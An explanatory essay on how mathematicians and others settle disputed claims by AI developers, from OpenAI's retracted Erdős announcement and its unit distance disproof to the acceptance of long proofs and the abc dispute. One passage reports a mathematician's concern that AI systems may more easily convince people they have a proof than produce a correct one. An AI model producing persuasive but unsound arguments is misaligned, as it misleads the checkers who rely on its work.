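# How Expert Communities Settle Disputed Claims by AI Developers

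## What a disputed claim is and what it takes to settle one

AI companies regularly make claims about their own models, such as that a model has proved a theorem, reached a certain score on a test, or is safe to release. Outsiders have to decide how much to believe, usually without access to the model and often without the training to judge the result. Sometimes they disagree with the company or with one another. *Adjudication* is the process by which a community decides whether a disputed claim stands. A *checker* is any person, organisation or program that examines someone else's claim. Mathematicians were adjudicating claims long before AI companies existed, and since 2025 they have had to judge those companies' claims as well. Two cases involving OpenAI, seven months apart, went very differently.

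### Two announcements about Erdős problems

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, scattered across more than a thousand papers. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one "open" or "solved". In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Weil also claimed progress on eleven more and said that all the problems had been open for decades. He deleted the post, but eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes it.

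Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had not known about the papers. Bloom warns on the site's problem pages that the label "open" reflects only the owner's current belief and that the owner may have missed some literature. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers took down most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

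In November, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies by OpenAI staff and academic scientists, gave a corrected account. It lists ten problems for which GPT-5 located "previously published solutions". Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet", which understates what it did. The solution to Problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, where even the published review of that paper missed it, and most of the work behind the solution was in an earlier article in German. Finding such a solution is useful, but it is different from solving an unsolved problem.

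The second announcement, on 20 May 2026, concerned the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the example from Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, nine dots in a row give eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. In 1946 Erdős showed that a grid with finer, carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more pairs. With a spacing of one fifth, a point in the grid has twelve neighbours at distance one instead of four, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that the number of pairs is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed $\delta>0$ and infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements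 with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs.

The model's construction starts from a lattice (a regular grid of points) in a space of many dimensions, where each coordinate of a point is itself a point in the plane. The lattice has many steps whose length is exactly 1 in every coordinate. The construction takes all the lattice points in a bounded region. From any point not too near the edge, each of these steps leads to another point in the region. The construction then keeps one coordinate of each point and discards the rest, which flattens the region onto the plane and turns every step into a pair of points one unit apart. Points near the edge are not counted, and in many dimensions these are most of the points, so the lattice must have enough steps to make up for them. Algebraic number theory provides lattices that do. As the number of dimensions $f$ grows, the number of points grows no faster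 than some constant to the power $f$, while the number of pairs per point grows at least as fast as another constant, greater than 1, to the power $f$. The number of pairs per point is therefore at least a fixed positive power of the number of points, which is what $n^{1+\delta}$ requires.

Alongside the announcement, nine outside mathematicians published a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). It contains a shorter and somewhat more general version of the proof, and a comment from each of the nine. Their version gives a $\delta$ of about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised this to 0.014. At that value, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02 rather than 2.

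The May claim was a precise statement with a proof anyone could read. The checkers had examined it before the company said anything in public, and they put their names to what they had checked. The October claim depended on a label from a website and on the verb "found", which can mean "discovered" or "located". Bloom checked that claim on X after the post had spread.

The May procedure had weaknesses too. OpenAI chose the checkers and approached them privately, and not all nine signatories checked the proof line by line. Timothy Gowers writes in the companion paper that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment, whereas Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI approached because he had some familiarity with that material, was soon convinced. These weaknesses matter little for a proof of a few pages that anyone can download, but they would matter a great deal for evidence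 that only the chosen checkers may see.

The mathematics was right both times. The ten papers that GPT-5 found do solve the ten problems. The claim that failed in October was about where the solutions had come from, a different kind of claim from the one the nine mathematicians checked in May.

### Four kinds of claim

The narrowest kind of claim is that a particular object is correct. The standard example is a proof, a chain of steps from accepted premises to a stated conclusion, in which a reader can test each step. A referee, an expert who advises a journal on whether to publish a submitted paper, needs nothing from the author except the paper. The same is true of a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians use Lean most, and plby has posted a Lean proof of OpenAI's counterexample in *Erdos90*. Who or what produced the object,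 and how many attempts failed first, have no bearing on whether it is correct. A single wrong step makes the proof invalid, although the theorem may still be true.

A *capability claim* is a statement that an AI system can do or has done a task. The most exact capability claims are scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 open Erdős problems because, they argue, the famous solved problems don't amount to a systematic study of what AI can do. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem, and must write its answers in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

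Checking a number like that means running the system again, even if each of the model's proofs is correct, because the score describes how the system performed under certain conditions. The result will depend on *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools, computing time and training that bring out what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October 2026, which solved many of the 68 problems at once. The 3% was accurate for one model on one budget, but anyone who had read it as the limit of what AI could do with those problems would have been badly wrong. Even the claim that "the model can solve the unit distance problem" depends on a success rate. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* interprets OpenAI's published chart of success rates as showing that the internal model succeeds about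 half the time on the largest budget. Tests also become less reliable once somebody publishes a solution, because later models may train on it.

A *provenance claim* is a statement about how a result came about, including how much of it was the model's own work, how new it is and what it cost. Weil's post made one, as did OpenAI in May when it said that AI had for the first time solved a prominent open problem "autonomously". Provenance claims are harder still to settle because nobody can rerun a discovery the way a checker with access to the model can rerun a benchmark. The evidence consists of whatever records the developer kept and is willing to show. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that such claims cannot currently even be refuted, since outsiders cannot see the training data, the full transcript or the failed attempts.

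That seems too strong for novelty, since Bloom refuted the October claim using only published papers. A single old paper is enough to refute novelty, though no number of fruitless searches can prove it. (Bubeck and colleagues call a publicly recorded fruitless search a "soft certificate", which is about right.) Mossel has the stronger argument on who did the work. Alon and colleagues say the model generated the original proof in one shot and people then polished the exposition, but Scientific American reported that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. The critic Gary Marcus holds that the proof was AI-assisted rather than AI-generated. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch weighed the two labels in Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) and chose "AI-generated" out of trust in Alon and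 colleagues, which is a sensible basis for an opinion but doesn't verify their account.

Last, a *safety claim* is a statement that a system will not cause some harm, or that the risk of it is low. For example, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, and the evaluation group METR reviewed that claim in October 2026. The usual way to check a safety claim is an audit, in which an outsider examines an organisation's records and practices against some standard. A *frontier AI audit* is an outside review of a leading developer's systems and safety claims, based on non-public information.

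Safety claims share the problems of the earlier kinds of claim. What a model might do wrong depends on what it can do, so elicitation matters, and much of the evidence is held inside the company. Safety claims are also about the future, and about uses that nobody has tried yet. A test that finds no harm is evidence about the conditions of the test. The only observation that would plainly refute a safety claim is the harm that everyone is trying to avoid. There is also less time to settle these claims, because a company that wants to release a model has a date in mind, whereas mathematicians can leave a proof in doubt for years with little effect on anyone else.

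"Harder" here means harder to confirm. Refuting can be easy at any level, as October showed.

### Five steps

Settling any kind of disputed claim takes the same five steps: stating the claim, handing over the evidence, checking the evidence, hearing objections and replies, and closing the case.

Stating a disputed claim mostly means separating an announcement into its parts. OpenAI's May announcement contained a theorem, a provenance claim and a suggestion that a model able to keep a complicated argument coherent would also be useful in biology and medicine. The nine mathematicians checked the theorem, not the whole announcement. Each part then needs precise wording. When Morrison wrote the theorem out in Lean in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, he had to specify ordinary straight-line distance, because using the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps would have made it a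 different problem. It also helps to name a *refuting condition*, an observation that would show the claim to be false, before anyone starts looking. For "previously unsolved", the condition is an earlier published solution. If anyone at OpenAI had written that down in October, the ten papers that GPT-5 had located would have met the condition.

The evidence a developer needs to release depends on which part of its claim is disputed. In May, OpenAI published the proof, the prompt, an abridged version of the model's reasoning and the chart of success rates. It withheld the original output, and the model was not available to the public. Checkers had everything they needed to verify the theorem, but much less of what they needed to verify that the model had worked "autonomously".

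Checking needs people who are both competent and willing. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks that verification went smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the same paper that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. If so, a checker's sense that an argument looks right is weaker evidence that it is correct than it used to be.

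Objections are most useful when they are specific enough to answer. Wood objected that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work, and the companion paper answers this by tracing the main ideas to the mathematicians who had them first, which anyone can verify. Gasarch suggested that the model's paper, which names only "OpenAI" as its author, should perhaps have named the three OpenAI researchers who ran the model and verified the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work on mathematics, replied that singling out the people at the end of the funnel was inappropriate. Gasarch deferred to him because he works there, although that also makes Bubeck an interested party.

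No one in mathematics has the authority to declare a claim settled. In practice, a claim is settled when people stop checking the result and start using it, which happened quickly in May. Besides Sawin's improvement, four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of sets of numbers (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). The October case ended with deleted posts and, a month later, a corrected list. A theorem stays settled unless someone finds a mistake, but a score or a safety claim applies to a particular version of a model. Because developers keep updating their models, settling one of those claims also requires recording which version the verdict covers.

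## How mathematicians come to accept a difficult proof

The nine mathematicians who checked OpenAI's unit distance proof had only a few pages to read. Other famous proofs have run to hundreds of pages or depended on computer calculations too long to repeat by hand, and mathematicians have sometimes taken years or decades to accept them. The process is much the same for long and short proofs, and a good part of it takes place outside the journals.

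### The usual route

Mathematicians who think they have a proof usually tell their colleagues first, at a blackboard or in a seminar. Then they post a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can download before a journal has reviewed it. Interested specialists read it, alone or in small groups, and write to the author when they get stuck. The author explains, rewrites a section or withdraws the claim. Meanwhile, a journal sends the paper to a referee. After publication, other mathematicians use the theorem in their own work, which tests it again, because a false theorem is likely to conflict with another result eventually.

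Refereeing is a less thorough check than outsiders tend to think. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with journal editors, and about a hundred technical referee reports. Journals usually ask only one person to check correctness, because the work takes so much effort that editors think duplicating it is wasteful. The check takes eight to ten hours on average, though one interviewee remembered spending six weeks on a paper. Referees rarely read line by line. They go to the step where they expect the difficulty to be, and someone who knows the problem well may open a 70-page paper at page 37. They skip steps that look plausible and tend to check papers by established authors less closely than those by newcomers.

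Referees seldom find an outright error in a proof. More often they find a *gap*, a step that the written argument doesn't justify. Every published proof leaves out routine steps, because including them all would make it too long to follow. So a gap may need only one more sentence, or it may be where the whole proof fails, and the referee often can't tell which. The author can usually fill the gap. Occasionally the author remains convinced, the referee is not, and neither can persuade the other. The same happened on a much larger scale with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture. One editor could not get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned only at a party that the specialists doubted the result but had not found the mistake.

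Peer review "adds a bit of certainty", as one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees put it. When referees miss a mistake, the person who finds it is usually trying to use the result, and is often the author. Important theorems therefore get far more checking than obscure ones, and a mistake in a paper that nobody reads may never be corrected. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

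### Proof as a social process

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) makes the best-known argument that acceptance works this way. The three computer scientists were attacking program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that software does what it should. Its supporters wanted programming to become more like mathematics, and the three replied that these supporters had misunderstood mathematics.

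De Millo and colleagues point out that published proofs aren't chains of formal deductions, and that for most theorems nobody has ever written such a chain. One theorist estimated that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis. Published proofs are also sometimes wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues argue that mathematicians must therefore get their confidence from what they do with a proof after it is written. They explain it to one another, put it in their own words, generalise it, use it, and connect it with other parts of mathematics. Nobody does any of this with a long formal verification of a program, because nobody can bear to read one. De Millo and colleagues conclude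 that people can't come to trust such verifications gradually, as they do theorems, and must either believe them blindly or not believe them at all.

The paper describes a dispute in which a new proof shifted opinion after careful reading of the existing proofs had not. An American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and although each team had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. A third team then obtained another proof, which agreed with the American result, and the Japanese team went away to reconsider.

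The main reply to the 1979 paper came thirty years later. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proof has a social side but deny that formal checking is opposed to it. They borrow a comparison with compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into instructions for the machine. People trust a compiler's output without reading it because they trust the compiler. In the same way, mathematicians could leave routine checking to a proof assistant and go on discussing the ideas. Asperti and colleagues also object to the preference for simple, attractive proofs in the 1979 paper. Some short statements have only enormously long proofs, and a community that believed only what it could comfortably read would have to give up those theorems. They quote a complaint by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that the 1979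 paper had contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive proponents held.

De Millo and colleagues were largely right that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process, but wrong to predict that formal verification was bound to fail. By 2009 researchers had formally verified compilers and parts of operating systems. De Millo and colleagues' account also leaves open how well the social process works, and four famous proofs give some idea of that.

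### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it in secret for seven years and announced a proof to about 200 people at the end of a lecture series in Cambridge in summer 1993. According to Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke*, he submitted a 200-page manuscript to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, whose editor divided it among six reviewers.

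One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months checking every logical step of his section with a French colleague, Luc Illusie. When they couldn't follow a step, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent a fix. In late August one of the answers didn't satisfy them, and when Wiles looked again he found that the argument failed at that point. Katz had already attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof without noticing the problem. He found it only when he had to follow every line, which, on Greiffenhagen's evidence, is more than most referees do.

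Wiles brought in a former student, Richard Taylor, and they had a complete proof in September 1994, after about a year's work. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, points out that their paper goes around the gap rather than closing it. Nobody ever repaired the original argument, so anyone who had defended it in 1993 because the theorem was probably true would have been defending a flawed proof, even though the theorem was true.

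Katz questioned a particular step, and Wiles agreed that it was a problem as soon as he had examined it, so there was no long quarrel. The new argument then went to specialists who could read it. Within a few years, Taylor and others had extended the method to prove all of a conjecture about elliptic curves, only part of which Wiles had needed.

### The Poincaré conjecture

In November 2002, Grigori Perelman posted the first of three papers that together proved the Poincaré conjecture and a much broader statement, the geometrization conjecture. He never submitted the proof to a journal. Roughly, the Poincaré conjecture is that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, the space can be stretched and bent into a sphere. The papers were so compressed that even experts couldn't tell just from reading them whether the proof was correct.

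Several teams wrote out the details of Perelman's proofs. Kleiner and Lott had posted the first version of *Notes on Perelman's Papers* (2006) by June 2003. They call the proofs "concise and, at times, sketchy", and they point out incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in two of the papers. At a workshop at Princeton in 2004, participants went through Perelman's second paper in detail. John Morgan and Gang Tian, who wrote a book on the proof, *Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*, say that the workshop did much to convince them that the arguments were complete and correct. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu wrote a third account, in which they replaced several of Perelman's arguments with their own.

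The teams disagreed about credit. *Structures of Three-Manifolds*, a commentary from 2006, called Cao and Zhu's account the first complete one and described the Kleiner–Lott notes from 2004 as "far from complete". Nobody in that dispute claimed that Perelman's proof was wrong. By the summer of 2006, three written accounts had set out the arguments in his terse papers in a form other specialists could follow, and the mathematics was no longer seriously in doubt.

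The three checks were not entirely independent, though. Morgan and Tian say that they referred to Kleiner and Lott's notes "countless times", and all four men had been at the Princeton workshop. If Kleiner and Lott had made a subtle mistake, Morgan and Tian might well have repeated it.

The Poincaré conjecture was also one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, had offered prizes of a million dollars each. To award the money, the institute needed a written rule for deciding when a proof has been accepted, which mathematicians generally do without. *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out the current version. The solution must appear in a refereed publication of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must have won "general acceptance in the global mathematics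 community", which the institute judges from signs such as independent publications, conferences and awards. The institute waits until these conditions are met before deciding whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, to examine the solution.

The institute checks a proof only after others have, and it doesn't take submissions from authors. The two-year wait gives other people time to use the result and find out whether it fails. Signs of acceptance are weaker evidence, since people may hold a conference about a proof because they believe it or because they are worried about it. The institute also gives no reasons for its decisions and can keep its deliberations secret for fifty years. That may be tolerable because everyone else can read the proof and form their own view. The institute awarded Perelman the prize in March 2010, more than seven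 years after his first paper, and he turned it down.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of it (exactly $\pi/\sqrt{18}$). Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It reduces the problem from an infinite packing to a single ball and its near neighbours. Each possible counterexample corresponds to a network that represents how those neighbours are arranged. A computer lists every possible network, and further calculations rule them out one at a time.

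Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture. After a heated debate, Hales published counterexamples to parts of Hsiang's proof. When Hales later submitted his own proof, the *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, while most papers get one. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review went on for years, until the referees "became exhausted and quit".

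*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes an account of the review which says that every specific assertion the referees checked in detail was essentially correct, and that they came away with "a strong degree of conviction". They could not certify the whole proof, but it was published in full in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. The editors of the *Annals* also adopted a policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but will look at how the authors have guarded against mistakes.

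Hales had stopped waiting by then. In January 2003 he announced a project to write the whole proof in a form that a proof assistant could check. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years and about half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but one set of inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time. At least three groups ran all of it, one of them an anonymous referee. (Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that an AI system at Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.)

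The project corrected hundreds of small errors. It also found a more significant one in what Hales and colleagues call the most technically challenging part of the original text. Twelve referees had spent years on the paper, but the error was still in the published version. The referees' general conviction was right, though, because the theorem is true and the strategy worked. The computer verified the theorem, but Hales and colleagues don't claim to have verified the original proof, because the team had rewritten it extensively using a different way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007.

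This case is awkward for the 1979 argument, which held that formal verifications would convince nobody. The referees ran out of energy before they could certify the proof, and a formal verification then certified it. But the verification took a large international collaboration, and outsiders reran it, so nobody had to take Hales's word for it. The case looks much more like what Asperti and colleagues described than like a machine replacing a community.

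### The classification of finite simple groups

A finite group is, roughly, a finite system of symmetries, and a simple group is one that does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor into smaller numbers. The classification theorem places every finite simple group in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions. Asperti and colleagues put the proof at over 10,000 pages in 500 journal articles by about a hundred authors, and probably nobody has checked all of it.

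Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but the proof still had a gap. For one class of groups, the "quasithin" ones, it relied on a long, unfinished manuscript that Geoffrey Mason never published. Specialists came to know about the gap, but mathematicians went on citing the classification as a theorem. It had been in general use for about twenty years when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, in a work of more than 1,200 pages.

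Part of the explanation is that the experts knew more than they had written down. Greiffenhagen cites a study by the historian Alma Steingart, who found that much of the work in this field circulated through personal and often informal communication rather than in published proofs. She describes the community as a "sieve" that separated local errors from serious ones. An insider could therefore have good grounds for thinking the gap was fixable, even though an outsider reading the journals would have had trouble learning that it existed.

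Mathematicians also used the theorem heavily in those twenty years without reaching a contradiction, which is evidence that the theorem is true but much weaker evidence that the proof is sound. If the list of groups was right but the missing part was impossible to prove by the methods Gorenstein's colleagues were using, nobody who used the list would have noticed. Reusing theorems is a good way to catch false ones, but it does little to catch bad proofs of true ones, which someone has to find by reading the proofs.

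### Whether mathematicians agree on what is valid

When Katz found the flaw in 1993, everyone who understood it agreed that it was a flaw. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested whether mathematicians always agree about the validity of short arguments. They showed 109 research-active mathematicians a single purported proof in undergraduate calculus and asked whether it was valid.

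The mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether to accept the argument. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and participants who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Those who accepted it then saw a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most didn't change their minds.

The people who accepted the proof seem to have seen the objection and thought that it didn't matter. If they had merely overlooked it, pointing it out should have changed their minds, as it did with Wiles. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

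A single calculus argument can't show how common such disagreement is, and later work suggests that it is not the norm. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found strong agreement about typical proofs that used standard methods. The mathematicians split over an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, and they knew that many of their colleagues would judge those two differently. Mathematicians therefore seem to share a standard for ordinary proofs but not for some less typical ones, which in 2019 included computer-assisted proofs.

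### What agreement among referees is worth

Suppose three referees all pass a proof. How much this should raise anyone's confidence depends on how often a referee misses a fatal error, and even more on whether the referees tend to miss the same errors. Nobody has good figures for either, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose three referees check each of 2,000 claimed proofs, half of which are correct and half of which contain a fatal error. The referees always pass a correct proof, but each misses a fatal error 30% of the time, independently of the others. All three miss the error in $0.3^3 = 2.7\%$ of the bad proofs, so 27 of the 1,000 bad proofs pass along with the 1,000 good ones. A proof that passes all three referees is therefore correct with probability 1,000/1,027, or about 97%.

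Now suppose that 10% of the fatal errors are in a blind spot that all the referees share. Perhaps the step looks obvious to anyone with the usual training, or everyone trusts the same earlier paper. All 100 of those bad proofs pass, along with about 24 of the other 900, and the probability that a passed proof is right drops to 1,000/1,124, or about 89%. More referees can catch the 24 but not the 100, so the probability can't rise above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%, however many referees are added.

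In general, if $m$ is the chance that a referee misses an ordinary error, $s$ is the share of errors in the common blind spot and $n$ is the number of referees, the probability that a unanimously passed proof is right is

$$\frac{1}{1+s+(1-s)\,m^n}.$$

| Referees who all pass the proof | No shared blind spot | 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 73% |
| 3 | 97% | 89% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 91% |

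Part of the drop from 97% to 89% occurs because the blind spot makes each referee miss 37% of all fatal errors instead of 30%. But three independent referees who each missed 37% would still together catch about 95% of them, so most of the drop comes from the referees missing the same errors.

The starting odds matter too. Even odds are generous for a famous problem, where most claimed proofs are wrong. If only one claim in ten is right, approval by three independent referees raises the probability to about 80%. With the shared blind spot, it rises only to about 47%, so a proof that three experts have passed is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If AI systems get better at writing arguments that merely look correct, as Melanie Matchett Wood fears, both the 30% chance that a referee misses an error and the 10% chance that the error is in the shared blind spot will go up.

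Correct proofs do not always pass review. The panel refereeing the proof of the Kepler conjecture spent years on it and never fully approved it, although it was essentially right. Greiffenhagen found a referee who, on a second reading, couldn't see why they had objected the first time.

After the first few referees, it is usually better to add a checker who is likely to make different mistakes than another of the same kind. Cao and Zhu's replacement arguments provided a more independent check than another careful reading of Perelman's papers would have. The third team in the topology dispute helped in the same way. Proof assistants add another kind of check because they can't skip any steps, including those that human referees skip because they look obvious.

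## When experts do not agree, as over the abc conjecture

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) at Kyoto University, released a claimed proof of the abc conjecture. Fourteen years later, mathematicians still disagree about whether it is valid. Most number theorists with an opinion think he gives no argument for one step. Mochizuki and a small group around him think the critics have refuted a different theory from his.

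### The conjecture

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns two positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ with no common factor, and their sum $c$. The *radical*, written $\mathrm{rad}(abc)$, is the product of the distinct primes that divide $a$, $b$ or $c$. For $4+5=9$ the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is 30, which is much larger than $c$.

That is the usual situation, but there are exceptions. For $5+27=32$ the radical is again 30, slightly less than 32. The most extreme known example is

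$$2 + 3^{10}\cdot 109 = 23^5,$$

where $c$ is 6,436,343 and the radical is only $2\cdot 3\cdot 23\cdot 109 = 15{,}042$. There are infinitely many milder exceptions. In $1+(9^n-1)=9^n$, the number $9^n-1$ is always divisible by 8, so two of its factors of 2 drop out of the radical, which is therefore less than three quarters of $c$. The conjecture has to leave room for such cases. It says that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a constant $K_\varepsilon$ such that every triple satisfies

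$$c < K_\varepsilon\,\mathrm{rad}(abc)^{1+\varepsilon}.$$

The conjecture implies that high powers of small primes rarely add up to another high power of small primes. It would have large consequences, including a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for all large $n$. If $x^n+y^n=z^n$, then $c$ is $z^n$, while the radical is at most $xyz$, which is less than $z^3$. The conjecture rules this out when $n$ is large.

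### From the 2012 papers to publication

Mochizuki's four papers run to more than 500 pages and develop what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The number theorist Ivan Fesenko started reading at once and found them "impossible to understand", according to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*, and the specialists closest to the subject could not understand them either. In 2015 a workshop at Oxford brought together arithmetic geometers who were new to IUT. Kiran Kedlaya, of the University of California, San Diego, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that it was enlightening but produced no breakthrough. A workshop in Kyoto followed in 2016. By the end of 2017, several readers had independently got stuck on the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper.

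In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German mathematicians, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They left convinced that Corollary 3.12 had no proof, and wrote a short manuscript, *Why abc is still a conjecture*. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory so much that it was no longer the same theory. After that, Kedlaya says, efforts to understand IUT stalled, partly because progress was slow and partly because many people believed that Scholze and Stix had found a fundamental inconsistency.

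The journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted the papers on 5 February 2020, according to Mochizuki's *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory* (2022). Mochizuki's own institute publishes the journal and he is its chief editor, as Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published* points out. He took no part in handling the papers, but two of his colleagues at the institute announced the acceptance. When the papers appeared in 2021, Scholze repeated his objection in a review for zbMATH, a database of mathematical literature, so anyone who looked up the proof could find both a refereed paper and a review rejecting it.

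### The disputed step

Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, gives a simple model of his strategy. It uses two copies of the positive whole numbers and matches each number $x$ in one copy with $x^N$ in the other, for some fixed $N$. If $N$ is 2, then 2 and 3 match 4 and 9. The matching preserves multiplication, since $2\times3=6$ matches $4\times9=36$, but not addition, since $2+3=5$ matches 25 and $4+9$ is 13. This mismatch in addition is harmless as long as the copies stay separate.

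Now measure the size of a number by its logarithm, $h$. The matching turns a size of $h$ into a size of $Nh$. Mochizuki claims to have an algorithm that uses only what the two copies have in common and builds a container in which both fit, with some blurring. If so, the two sizes can be compared on a single scale and differ by at most some error $C$:

$$Nh \le h + C, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \le \frac{C}{N-1}.$$

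This can't work for ordinary whole numbers, which have no largest size, and Mochizuki doesn't claim that it can. In the real theory, $h$ measures an elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation) built from $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the error depends on the primes that divide them. A bound of this kind leads to the abc conjecture. Theorem 3.11 of the third paper describes the container, and Corollary 3.12 states the inequality. In *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller spaces II* (2023), Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona, who later joined the dispute, calls the corollary the "key result" behind the strategy.

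The dispute is about what justifies putting $h$ and $Nh$ on the same scale. Scholze and Stix treated the copies as interchangeable, as mathematicians usually do with copies of the same object. When they then followed the theory's scales for measuring size around a loop of identifications, they did not return to the scale they started with, much as someone might change money through several currencies and end up with a multiple of the original sum. Allowing an error as large as that multiple removes the mismatch, but the inequality then becomes something like $Nh\le Nh+C$, which is true of every $h$ and so puts no limit on it.

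Mochizuki answers that the labels keeping the copies apart are essential, and that his critics changed the argument by erasing them. The critics think that labels on identical objects are only bookkeeping, and that something else has to justify the comparison. When Mochizuki says he had a different comparison in mind, they consider that a new argument, which he has never written out convincingly.

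### The best case for each side

Scholze and Stix only need to be right that the published proof leaves a gap, even if someone could later fill it. They spent a week questioning Mochizuki, the proof's author, and he could not show them where the details they had left out made a difference. Scholze also has a reason to think those details can't help. IUT passes from a curve to its fundamental group, an algebraic object that records the ways of covering the curve, to discard part of the structure. But one of Mochizuki's own theorems shows that, for the curves in question, the group determines the curve. If this step discards nothing, it is hard to see how it could create the freedom the argument needs.

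In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), Mochizuki replies that the Scholze–Stix manuscript never passed peer review and never states precisely how the simplified theory relates to the original. The second point is a good one, because a flaw in a simplified version is a flaw in the original only if the simplification is faithful. Scholze and Stix expressed confidence that restoring the details would change nothing, but they did not prove that the simplification was faithful. Mochizuki adds that they have refused his repeated offers of further discussion. He is less persuasive when he says that mathematicians have verified IUT "countless times", because people who learned a theory from its author may well share his blind spots.

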